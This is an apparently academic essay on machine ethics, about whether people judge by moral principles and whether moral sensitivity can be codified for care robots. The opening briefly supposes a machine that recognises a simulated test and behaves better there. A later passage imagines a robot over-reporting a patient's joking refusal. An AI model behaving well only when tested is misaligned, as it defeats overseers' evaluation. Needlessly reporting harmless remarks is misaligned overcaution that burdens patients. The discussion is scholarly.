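Another worry is that a machine without feelings could act in accordance with its principles without ever being motivated by them. *Artificial Persons* answers this by considering why the distinction matters in politics. The political philosopher John Rawls wanted citizens to be committed to justice, because people who follow the rules only while it suits them will stop when they become powerful enough. On this reading, the reliability of the commitment matters, not how it feels. Nobody can experiment on a citizen's whole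 political life, but one could place a machine in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others, and check whether it applied the same principles in both.

This is a sensible test, though it would prove little if the machine could recognise a simulation and behaved better in one. *Artificial Persons* also does not claim that current systems have the commitment it describes.

Much of the disagreement depends on what we want the machine to be. If we want a machine that we can blame, or that can share the daughter's burden, Sparrow and Véliz may well be right that better engineering is not enough. But most machine ethicists use "artificial moral agent" in a sense that requires neither. The care robot needs to detect distress reliably and respond well, and a designer can work on that without first settling what consciousness is.

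### Morality first?

In *Morality First?*, Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different objection, this one to building AI systems that respond to moral values first and to other human values later. He argues that nobody has given a good reason to start with morality, or with any other single domain of value. He adds that, on at least one view about value, doing so would distort what the system learns.

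In the care home example, the patient's refusal involves her right to decide, her health, her privacy, her sense of humour and her liking for a quiet evening. People do not usually sort these into moral and non-moral values before they respond. A robot that had learned only about rights and harms might treat a joke about the awful taste of the tablets as a refusal it had to report.

Sharadin's objection applies equally to theory-first designers who install a moral theory and leave everything else for later, and to cognition-first designers who train an agent on fairness alone and hope to add other values afterwards. It applies much less to Railton's proposal, because his learner acquires moral sensitivity along with language, practical skills and an understanding of other people. But a designer who teaches moral and other values together has to decide how the machine should weigh them, and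 a moral theory alone would not tell her how much weight to give a patient's quiet evening.

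## Does human moral judgment come from applying principles?

Designers who want to build the capacities behind moral judgment need to know what those capacities are. Critics of the theory-first approach think that people judge first and theorise afterwards. If people instead judge by applying principles, a machine that applies principles would resemble them more than the critics suppose.

A nurse might consciously recall that competent patients have a right to refuse and conclude that she should leave, or she might apply the same principle without being aware of it. Similarly, English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", although few could state the rule. Evidence that people seldom reason consciously from principles therefore does not show whether principles produce their judgments unconsciously.

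### Intuitions and the reasons people give for them

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and studied the reasons they gave. He thought that people's moral reasoning becomes more sophisticated as they develop, and that this conscious reasoning determines their judgments. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued against Kohlberg's tradition that such reasoning is mostly an effect of people's moral judgments rather than their cause.

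Haidt called his alternative the *social intuitionist model*. He defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval but no awareness of having weighed evidence. Reasoning takes effort and proceeds in steps, at least some of them conscious. He counts both as forms of cognition, so he is not claiming that people judge by emotion instead of thought.

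On this model, an intuition normally causes the judgment, and the person then looks for arguments to support it, as a lawyer does for a client. Her arguments can still influence other people, mainly by getting them to see the act differently, which gives them a new intuition. She can also change her own mind by imagining herself in someone else's place, or by logic alone. Haidt thinks logic seldom overrides an intuition unless the intuition is weak.

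Much of his evidence comes from outside morality. In one experiment, Nisbett and Schachter gave people electric shocks, first giving some of them a dummy pill and telling them it would produce the same symptoms as a shock. Those who took the pill tolerated four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. The others made up explanations, and one suggested that building radios as a teenager might have helped. People may be just as wrong about why they condemn an act.

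Haidt also reinterprets findings that seem to favour reasoning. People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, but he suggests that their opposition might produce the belief rather than result from it. In an earlier study with Koller and Dias, he asked Americans and Brazilians about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, yet they usually condemned the acts. Their answers about how much it would bother them to watch predicted their judgments better than their answers about harm did.

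These findings support a claim about how people judge, and Haidt did not conclude that they judge well. He presented the model as a plausible alternative and accepted that following intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy. He also held that reasoning can run on any rule-following organism or machine, whereas intuition depends on the brain and body that house it. If so, theory-first designers have programmed the part of moral thinking that is easier to move into a machine but produces fewer of our judgments. Haidt may overstate this contrast, though, since Guarini's small network gave plausible verdicts on new cases without a brain, a body or a stated principle.

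### Julie and Mark

In Haidt's best-known example, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them at once, then offer reasons that the story seems to rule out, such as the danger of inbreeding. Many eventually say they know it is wrong but can't explain why. Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy called this *moral dumbfounding*, which means holding on to a moral judgment, in a stubborn and puzzled way, without supporting reasons.

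The original study, from 2000, never appeared in a journal. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia heard the story about the siblings, a story about cannibalism, and the Heinz dilemma, which the experimenters expected to prompt ordinary reasoning. The experimenters also asked them to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls. At first, 20% of the students thought that what the siblings did was OK. After an interviewer challenged their reasons, the figure rose to 32%, so most still did not approve.

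Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that such people had run out of reasons. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that sex would not damage their relationship and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

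Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as the original study. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the original standard. Yet all 21 still doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, who all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed, or required, to answer as if nobody would be harmed.

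The third study surveyed 53 students over several weeks to find any who had no reason to condemn the siblings. Fourteen students believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of them had nevertheless condemned it. When interviewers pressed these four, one changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

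This figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than it might be, because 39 of the 53 students had a reason and so could not count as dumbfounded. It is more informative to compare students with and without a reason. Of the 39 with one, 32 condemned the siblings, compared with 4 of the 14 without one. People's judgments apparently largely match their reasons. But Haidt's point about abortion applies here too, since students who already disapproved may have found the story's happy ending harder to believe. Royzman and colleagues accept that people sometimes infer harm from wrongness, but reply that someone who sincerely believes in the harm still has a reason.

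That reply works better as a defence of people's rationality than as an explanation of what causes their judgments. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues make this point with the example of a man who decides that going for a swim would be too much effort. When his friend mentions that the beach will be crowded, he agrees that this is another reason to stay away, although it did not cause his decision.

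McHugh and colleagues counted participants as having a reason only if they had both mentioned it themselves and endorsed it. They tested 110 people online, which removed the pressure of an interview, and 20 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Royzman's exclusion rules left 14 participants, none of them dumbfounded, while the new rules left 52, of whom eight were dumbfounded. Royzman's rules had also excluded 12 of the 22 people who said that the siblings did nothing wrong, because the rules treated them as having a reason to condemn the siblings. Endorsing a principle is therefore poor evidence that somebody used it.

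Dumbfounding thus seems to be real but uncommon, even with a story designed to produce it. The new test also has a gap, because it treats a principle that someone cannot state as one that did not guide her. According to the lecture notes *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?*, dumbfounding shows that some moral intuitions do not result from reasoning from *known* principles. Those intuitions could still result from reasoning from unknown ones.

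People could also start by applying a principle and later make the same judgment without thinking of it. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, suggest that moral judgment is like other kinds of categorization, a skill that becomes automatic with practice. Someone can acquire the habit by deliberately applying a rule many times, or by picking up other people's reactions. People rarely discuss taboos such as incest, so they learn the reaction without the reasons. On this account, an experienced nurse's instant judgment might have begun with a rule she learned in training, so we can infer little from the speed of a judgment about how it was learned.

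### Which principles people can state

In 2006 Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser looked for principles in people's judgments before asking whether people could state them. Several hundred website visitors judged pairs of dilemmas that differed in one respect. They tended to judge harm more severely when the agent caused it rather than failed to prevent it, when it was the means of saving people rather than a side effect, and when the agent touched the victim.

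The researchers then asked people to justify the differences between their verdicts. Most could cite the difference between acting and failing to act, and many mentioned physical contact. But most could not cite the difference between a means and a side effect, even though their verdicts had depended on it. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, counts such failures as dumbfounding. It reports that only one of the three principles dumbfounded a majority, and that the rate for the others was as low as 19%.

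This experiment is better evidence than the story of Julie and Mark because it varied the feature in question and did not have to rely on what people said about themselves. The result supports both sides. People respond to something they cannot articulate, as the critics maintain, but it looks like the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers have written down and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have programmed. People's ability to state a principle is weaker evidence that they used it, since they might notice the physical contact only when asked to justify their judgment.

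According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Bjorklund reported that giving people an additional mental task made dumbfounding more common but left their judgments unchanged. If conscious reasoning had produced the judgments, we would expect the task to affect them too. It seems to have interfered only with the search for justifications, although it might have disrupted an unconscious principle no more than a feeling.

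### Brain scans and brain damage

Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist, thinks people make moral judgments both by reasoning from principles and by reacting emotionally. In a 2001 study, he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered about 60 dilemmas. Some were "personal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Others were "impersonal", such as whether to divert the trolley with a lever, and a third group had nothing to do with morality. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the other two kinds, while areas associated with working memory were less active.

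Greene developed a *dual-process theory* from this and later work. In this theory, automatic emotional responses lead people to judge that they must not push the man, which fits a duty-based theory. When they judge that they should save the greater number, as a consequentialist theory would recommend, the judgment comes from slower, controlled reasoning. If he is right, the critics' account covers only some moral judgments, because someone who overcomes her revulsion by comparing five deaths with one is reasoning much as Jeremy does.

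Greene's study had only nine participants in each of its two experiments, and the personal dilemmas differed from the impersonal ones in many ways besides the emotion they aroused. Brain activity that accompanies a judgment may also be its result rather than its cause. Greene's team also reported that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, as if they had to suppress an emotion first. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this pattern came from a few dilemmas that nearly everyone rejected quickly.

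Evidence from brain damage is more useful because the damage comes before the judgment. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the bridge of the nose that is important for emotion. In most dilemmas, the patients answered much like healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. But they were considerably more willing to endorse harming one person to save several in difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone in hiding.

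Haidt had used Antonio Damasio's earlier finding that such patients still know moral rules and solve hypothetical dilemmas normally, but make disastrous decisions in their own lives. Koenigs's result refines this by suggesting that emotion also contributes to some hypothetical judgments. But the study had only six such patients, and losing emotion need not turn someone into a calculating utilitarian. The same year, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this damage were unusually likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game. They gave up money to punish the other player, which looks more like anger than detachment.

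If emotions commonly cause moral judgments, inducing emotions should change those judgments. Researchers have tested this many times with disgust, for instance by using a bad smell. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* cites a meta-analysis of more than 50 such studies, in which disgust made judgments harsher by only about a ninth of a standard deviation. Even this effect disappeared after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. These findings count against the claim that feelings unrelated to the situation being judged drive moral judgment. But they provide little evidence about emotions that respond to what matters in the situation, such as a nurse's distress at a patient's distress.

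### A grammar of morality

The legal philosopher John Mikhail offers the strongest version of the view that principles produce moral judgments. He draws on Noam Chomsky's theory that speakers unconsciously use a grammar to work out the structure of sentences, and proposes that people likewise have a *moral grammar*, a set of unconscious rules they apply to the structure of actions.

On Mikhail's account, the mind first forms a description of what happened. It puts the events in chronological order, works out what caused what, and identifies which effects are good or bad. It then determines the agent's goal, the means to that goal and the side effects. It applies rules only after these steps. The rules include a prohibition on intentional battery, which is roughly touching or striking someone without consent, and a version of the principle of double effect.

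In the footbridge case, pushing the man is a battery, and it is the means of stopping the trolley, so the rules forbid it. Pulling the lever also causes a death, but the death is a side effect of turning the trolley away, and the good effect outweighs the bad, so the rules permit pulling it. The theory explains both verdicts without reference to how either case makes anyone feel.

Mikhail tested his theory of moral grammar with two cases in which you pull a lever and one man dies. In one, you divert the trolley onto a loop of track that leads back to the five workers, and it stops only because it hits a heavy man standing on the loop. In the other, a heavy object on the loop will stop the trolley, but a man is standing in front of the object. More people permit the second action, in which the death is a side effect. In later experiments, Greene and colleagues found that the distinction between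 means and side effects mattered mainly when the agent also used muscular force on the victim, so a complete grammar would have to include force as well.

A rule of this kind would help a programmer even if no one could state it before the experiments. She can change one feature of a case at a time, see when nurses' verdicts change, and write down the rule that best accounts for the pattern, as linguists do with speakers' judgments about sentences. The Andersons did something similar when they used MedEthEx to extract a principle from ethicists' verdicts. If moral judgment works like this, the fact that people judge without consulting a theory is no objection to programming one.

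But a rule can fit people's judgments without producing them. To show that people apply Mikhail's rules, we need evidence that they form the descriptions the rules operate on, and that they do so before they judge. An experiment Joshua Knobe published in 2003 casts some doubt on that order. In it, a company chairman starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. If the effect is bad, most people say he harmed the environment intentionally, but if it is good, most don't say he helped it intentionally. Their moral opinion of the effect seems to influence how they describe what he intended.

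Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, objects to the claim that the grammar is innate. Mikhail claimed only "modest support" for an inborn moral faculty and allowed that experience must trigger and shape it. Richter replies that people have to learn from their culture and from technical knowledge which effects count as side effects. For example, a carer who knows nothing about sedatives cannot tell whether a tablet is meant to make the patient drowsy or does so as a side effect.

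Whether the rules are innate hardly matters to a programmer, who could install learned rules just as easily. Richter's point about knowledge matters more. Mikhail's participants read short stories that told them who did what and why, while a care robot would have to find this out for itself. Some of Mikhail's rules are meant to turn events into a structured description, so he addresses a problem that theory-first designers often ignore. But if producing that description draws on everything people know about drugs, families and embarrassment, the short list of moral rules would be a small part of the whole program.

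The rules would also describe how people judge, and people may judge badly. A perfect moral grammar would let a machine reproduce ordinary verdicts about trolley problems, but it could not be used to determine whether those verdicts are correct.

### What if everyone did that?

Universalization, which resembles Kant's test, provides other evidence that people judge in a principled way. In 2020 Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether people universalize by asking them about a fisherman who wants to use a new, more effective hook. The fish in the lake will survive if a few people use the hook but die out if many do. The researchers varied how many other people wanted to use it, while the fisherman's own action remained harmless.

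People judged him more harshly when more of the others were interested. The consequences of his action can't explain this difference, because they were the same in either case, and there was no established rule about the hook. A mathematical model of universalization by Levine and her colleagues predicted adults' judgments better than rival models. Children showed a comparable pattern, though few of them are likely to have learned universalization from philosophy.

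These results are evidence against the idea that moral judgment is only a set of trained reactions. People judged an unfamiliar act systematically, and their verdicts depended on a hypothetical situation. But they may not have asked what would happen if everyone used the hook. They might have condemned the same fisherman because they thought it unfair for one man to take an advantage that others wanted and were doing without. Levine and her colleagues also regard universalization as one of several methods, alongside rules and the assessment of outcomes, so someone must still decide when it applies.

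Like Kant's test, universalization depends on how someone describes the act. "Leaving work early" and "collecting a sick child from school" may describe the same act, but the procedure gives a different answer for each. A programmer could write the procedure in a few lines, but the machine would need considerable social knowledge to supply its inputs.

### Knowing the rules without caring

The critics also hold that a theory guides only an agent who is already motivated by what matters. Psychopaths seem to be a natural test of this claim, because they apparently know what other people consider wrong and do it anyway.

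Haidt relies on the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's case studies of intelligent people without delusions who understood the harm they did to others but felt no remorse. He also cites research on ordinary people, whose scores on tests of moral reasoning are only weakly and inconsistently related to their behaviour once researchers control for intelligence. In two studies, people known for exceptional service to others scored no higher than anyone else on tests like Kohlberg's. Haidt concludes that emotion and self-control do more than reasoning to determine how people act.

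In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked whether psychopaths know what is wrong the way others do. Most children distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, which they think a teacher could permit. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in secure British hospitals. The psychopaths did not make this distinction and referred less often to the victim's welfare.

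Surprisingly, the psychopaths in Blair's study treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs. Blair suspected that they were trying to impress the people who might release them. If so, their answers may reflect that aim more than their understanding of the difference.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore changed the test in 2012. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them how many of those acts other people considered wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners then had to pick out those acts, so they could no longer call everything wrong. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed, but some components of psychopathy did, as did intelligence. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

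Critics can use either result, but each supports a different objection. If Blair was right, people who lack normal emotional responses never fully grasp moral norms, so feeling or something like it is part of moral knowledge. If psychopaths can grasp the norms, their behaviour shows that someone can know them without caring about them. The second claim now has better support, but it threatens theory-first design less. EthEl notifies the overseer whenever its principle favours doing so, and it has no competing goal. A machine would have the psychopath's problem if it stored a moral theory as information and pursued some other goal.

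The test is narrow in any case, because sorting acts that someone else has described requires much less than noticing during a busy evening that a widow wants company.

### From causes to doubts

Greene thinks discoveries about moral psychology should change some of our moral views. He argues that people object to pushing the man off the footbridge largely because they respond automatically to harm that is "up close and personal". Yet whether you kill someone with your hands or with a lever seems to make no moral difference in itself. He concludes that we should put less trust in that response, and in the duty-based theories that philosophers have built to justify it. He has more confidence in consequentialist reasoning, particularly for new problems on which evolution and experience could not have trained our intuitions.

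In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker replies that brain scans contribute almost nothing to this argument. In the best of the several versions he considers, the premises are that our judgments about such cases respond to whether the harm is personal, and that this feature is morally irrelevant. The second premise is a moral claim, which brain scans cannot establish. Berker adds that once we have reached it by reflecting on cases, we already have a reason to dismiss the judgment, whatever part of the brain produced it. Consequentialist judgments might also be flawed, perhaps because they ignore features that do matter.

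Berker is right that Greene needs the moral premise, because explaining a judgment, such as the footbridge verdict, could not by itself discredit it. But he underrates the first premise. People often cannot tell what their judgments respond to, as the experiment on means and side effects showed. Suppose a hospital's records show that its nurses argue more with retired cleaners than with retired professors, although every nurse sincerely denies it. Everyone already agrees that a patient's former job should make no difference, so the moral premise is trivial here, but we learn something from the data.

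The footbridge case is harder because people disagree about the moral premise. Someone who thinks it matters whether you use a person's body as a tool can accept all of Greene's findings and keep her verdict. Experiments on force, contact and intention can still show which of these features she would have to defend. Designers who train a machine on human verdicts would benefit from the same information, but they would have to decide for themselves which features the machine should ignore.

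### What would count for each side

The trolley experiments cannot show on their own whether people judge by applying principles, because the experimenters have already decided what to include in each story. A better test would use recordings of ordinary situations, such as evenings in a care home. One group of people would describe the recordings without judging anyone's behaviour, and another group would judge the behaviour. Researchers would fit a short set of rules to some of the descriptions and judgments, then use the rules to predict people's judgments of new recordings.

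Success would favour the theory-first side, especially if changing only a feature mentioned in the rules changed people's verdicts but not their emotional reactions. Designers would then have good reason to think that much of human moral judgment can be programmed, even if people could not recognise the rules as their own. The critics' remaining objection would be that the descriptions are hard to produce.

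The critics' case would be stronger if the rules kept failing on new recordings and each failure required another special case. It would also be stronger if people could not adequately describe the recordings without judging them. For example, they might call a carer "persistent" or "bullying" depending on whether they thought she had acted wrongly. A programmer could not then assign description and moral judgment to separate parts of the machine, because the description would already contain the judgment.

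## Can moral sensitivity be written down as rules?

Even if people call a carer "bullying" only after they have judged her, a programmer might still hope to write rules for when words like "bullying", "cruel", "frightened" and "stubborn" apply, so that the program could describe a case without human help. This depends on *codifiability*, the possibility of stating what a competent moral judge knows as a finite set of rules. The philosophers John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy have both argued against it. McDowell thinks that following any moral code will eventually lead to wrong judgments in some cases, and Dancy thinks that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. Even if they are mistaken, a machine with good rules may not have enough time to apply them.

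### Missing a party

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) begins with a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness but must also notice when something else matters more. For example, a plan may upset one person, but the more important fact may be that another has a right to go ahead with it. McDowell infers that nobody can be fully kind without also being fair, and that the virtues are a single sensitivity to what situations require.

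In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and open to being comforted. Her concern for her friends and her awareness that this one needs her don't fully explain what she does, because they don't show why she acted on that concern and not on another. If she had promised the host that she would come, a ranking that put friends' troubles above promises would explain her choice. But that ranking would give the wrong answer if the trouble were a lost umbrella, or if she had promised to give the speech at the host's seventieth birthday.

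McDowell denies that anyone could write down such rankings in advance for everything that might happen. On his account, a virtuous person sees one fact about the situation as the salient one, and this activates the right concern. Her friend's need *silences* the party, which stops being a reason at all rather than becoming a slightly weaker one. In MedEthEx, by contrast, each duty keeps its score whatever the other scores are.

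McDowell argues that someone who judges without a formula need not be guessing or just expressing her tastes. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and continues the series correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the rule he was taught and the one he now follows. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue a series because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and no mechanism in their heads guarantees that agreement. If arithmetic can depend on this shared sense and still have right answers, so can ethics.

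This argument defends uncodified judgment well, but it doesn't show that moral judgment can't be codified. It applies equally to adding 2, which a pocket calculator can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that Kantians would have little to worry about if the categorical imperative turned out to have the same status as a basic rule of logic.

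McDowell's case against the programmer therefore depends on his claim that every moral code runs into exceptions. He doesn't prove this, but the failure of past principles gives it some support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares the search for moral principles with philosophers' long search for the exact conditions for knowledge. Nobody has found conditions that are widely accepted, and one plausible explanation is that none exist. A programmer can reply that philosophers look for principles short enough to remember, whereas a program could store a million exceptions. But somebody would still have to discover each exception, and the program could harm a patient if one were missed.

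### Returning a stolen book

Dancy starts from individual reasons. One example in the essay *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* is a book you borrowed from an acquaintance. Having borrowed it is normally a reason to return it to him, but then you learn that he stole it. Ross might say that you still have a duty to return the book to him, but that a stronger duty to its owner overrides it. On Dancy's view, you no longer have any reason to return it to the thief.

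Dancy's general claim is the *holism of reasons*, the view that a feature that is a reason for an act in one context may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. Some features of the context, which he calls enablers, allow another feature to count as a reason, and others defeat or strengthen that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it if the audience will appreciate it, a stronger reason if everyone has become too gloomy, and perhaps no reason at all if the remark is offensive. Dancy uses holism to defend particularism, which denies that moral judgment needs principles.

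Holism does rule out one simple kind of program. Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, describes a bluffing game in which the fact that a statement is a lie can count in its favour. Suppose a program scores a statement by starting with a constant *c*, adding *a* if the statement is a lie and *b* if the speaker is playing the game, and approving of it if the total is positive. Suppose also that truthfully announcing your cards spoils the game for everyone. The program then has to satisfy four conditions:

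- It should approve of honesty outside the game, so *c* > 0.
- It should reject a lie outside the game, so *a* + *c* < 0.
- It should approve of a lie in the game, so *a* + *b* + *c* > 0.
- It should reject honesty in the game, so *b* + *c* < 0.

Adding the conditions for approval gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0, but adding the conditions for rejection gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0. No choice of weights can satisfy both, so a program that adds up a fixed weight for each of these features will get at least one case wrong.

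A conditional rule avoids this problem, because the programmer can write that lying counts against a statement outside bluffing games and for it inside them. Replying to Dancy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue more generally that reasons can depend on context in ways that someone could codify. They think Kant was arguably a holist of this sort. For him, making someone happy counts in an act's favour only if the happiness, and the way of bringing it about, are consistent with the moral law. Jeremy would count a sadist's pleasure, but its programmers could add a condition that excludes it.

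Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". This matters to philosophers who want principles to explain why acts are right. But a programmer could use an accidental regularity, as long as it kept holding in the cases her robot encountered.

The philosopher Selim Berker has a different objection, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Particularists say that reasons change with context and that no finite formula describes how they combine into a verdict. Berker argues that these claims together make it unclear what particularists mean by calling something a reason in favour of an act. Designers of learning systems would face a practical version of this problem. If the effect of a patient's age on a robot's decision depended on every other detail in a way that nobody could describe, a nurse would learn very little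 from seeing "age" listed among the robot's reasons.

### Rules with room for exceptions

Some philosophers keep principles but build exceptions into them. For McKeever and Ridge, a *default principle* identifies a feature that provides a reason unless something defeats it. They think knowing what to do in a particular case presupposes only default principles. But they argue that a wise person, who can judge reliably in a full range of new situations, must be responding to a complete set of principles without exceptions, even if she cannot state them. Critics such as Mark Schroeder reply that this exaggerates how reliable wise people are. If even the best judges sometimes fail in a completely new situation, their success elsewhere does not require a complete set of principles.

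Others propose *hedged principles*, which contain a general qualification. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong." "That's it" means no other moral principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little instead hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions, and that a game in which deception is part of the fun is not normal in the relevant way.

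Holton's qualification would be easy to program, and Dargasz's learning agent already uses obligations that other obligations can override. The program would apply a rule unless it found another principle that defeated it. But it would also apply the rule if its programmers had failed to think of the defeating principle. Suppose a care robot accepts refusals unless a stored principle overrides that rule. If nobody has included a principle about delirium, the robot will accept a delirious patient's refusal, and its reasoning will look the same as in an ordinary case.

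Lance and Little's version doesn't need a complete list of exceptions, but it requires the robot to recognise when conditions are normal, which is very close to the sensitivity that the programmer hoped to replace with rules. Hedged principles describe what people believe better than exceptionless ones do, but most of the programmer's difficulty remains, because the machine still has to determine when the hedge applies.

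### How anyone learns the word "right"

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith offer a more ambitious reply to particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start with how our moral judgments depend on descriptive information, which is stated without moral terms. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge she acted wrongly. Then we learn she had to break it to save a life, and we decide she acted rightly. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original verdict.

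Everyone learns to use "right" from a limited number of cases and then applies it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible unless right acts shared some pattern, however complicated, that could be described in non-moral terms. Without one, they argue, a learner would have nothing to carry over to new cases. They can accept that individual reasons vary with context, since a complicated pattern can produce that variation.

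McDowell had already considered how people learn from so few examples. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and then acts correctly in new cases by herself. This is remarkable, but he thinks it would be at least as remarkable if she had extracted a universal formula from so little teaching. He suggests that examples can refine her sense of which situations are alike because she already shares a human nature and a way of life with her teachers.

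The mathematics of learning helps to show what is at issue. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives a standard formula for the number of examples that is enough for a learner choosing among a finite number of possible rules:

number of examples = (1/ε) × ln(|*H*|/δ).

Here |*H*| is the number of rules the learner considers, ε is the highest error rate we will tolerate, and δ is the highest chance we will accept that the learned rule's error rate exceeds ε. The formula assumes that one of the rules is correct and that new cases come from the same source as the examples. If ε and δ are both 5% and the learner considers a million rules, about 336 examples are enough.

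Suppose instead that each case has ten yes-or-no features and that any assignment of verdicts to cases is possible. There are only 1,024 different cases, but 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into right and wrong. By the formula, the learner then needs about 14,000 examples, many times the number of different cases, so she could simply memorise the verdict on each case. Without some restriction on the possible patterns, she can't infer anything about one case from the verdicts on others.

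This supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith insofar as learners can succeed only if there is some regularity to find. But it also supports McDowell's view that learners must start with a sense of which similarities matter, because otherwise they would have too many regularities to choose from. The remaining dispute is whether someone without that sense could describe the regularity. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, defends the particularist view that there is no such description, and finds no compelling argument against it from Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

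Even if moral judgments follow a pattern, it might be far too long for anyone to write down. Particularists and their opponents agree that if one act is right and another wrong, the acts must also differ in some other way. In principle, then, one could list every possible situation with its verdict. Both sides generally agree that this list wouldn't count as a set of moral principles, because it would be enormous, full of irrelevant detail and useless for explaining anything.

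A trained neural network is like a compressed version of the list. Its verdicts follow from a finite set of numbers, so in one sense someone has codified them, but the numbers aren't a principle that a doctor or a programmer could examine. McDowell's argument is therefore a bigger problem for a programmer who wants to write the rules herself than for one who trains a network to behave as if it had them. The second programmer's problem is that a network might agree with every verdict in its training and still misjudge new cases, just as Wittgenstein's pupil adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004.

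### Learning from cases

In *Moral Artifacts*, a student thesis from 2018–19, Jun Kyung You complains that AI researchers expect moral philosophers to have a formal specification of ethics ready for use. He recommends a particularist approach to machines instead. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn to make moral judgments without principles. Guarini's 2006 experiments, with a network trained on cases of killing and letting die, were an early test of this.

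Guarini trained a neural network on short descriptions of who had killed someone or let someone die, each with a motive or a consequence and his verdict on the case. The network then gave plausible answers to new cases without any stated principle to guide it.

This is encouraging for Dancy, although the network may have found a pattern that someone could state as a principle. It is less relevant to McDowell. If self-defence mattered in a case, Guarini had already included it in the description, so the network never had to pick it out from everything else that happened in a fight.

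Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, want machines to learn from a much richer environment. Following Aristotle, they hold that practical wisdom requires experience of particular situations, and they think reinforcement learning suits this idea well. They would first build a machine able to form habits, then let it learn from other people's reactions, from reflecting on its own past actions, and from observing people of good character. But a machine that learns from a good nurse has to work out which parts of her behaviour to copy, since she may speak as softly to her bank on the telephone as she does to a frightened patient.

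In *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024), the philosopher Joris Graff argues that the main kinds of artificial moral agent cannot overcome such problems completely. Drawing on McDowell and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle, he describes moral sensitivity as an uncodified practical skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how. He thinks top-down machines are too rigid, because a fixed set of rules cannot cover the variety of features that a sensitive person responds to. He thinks bottom-up machines may generalise from their examples in undesirable ways, because they do not share what Wittgenstein called a *form of life*, the common practices and reactions that lead people to draw similar lessons from the same examples. Graff still thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality,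 where sensitivity matters less.

His objection to top-down machines is strong against a robot that faces unforeseen situations alone, but weaker against MedEthEx, which has a narrow task and a doctor to help it. His objection to bottom-up machines applies well to Guarini's network, which had no information about people beyond its few cases. A hybrid would not automatically escape either problem. It might learn exceptions that its programmers had missed, but it could also generalise them badly.

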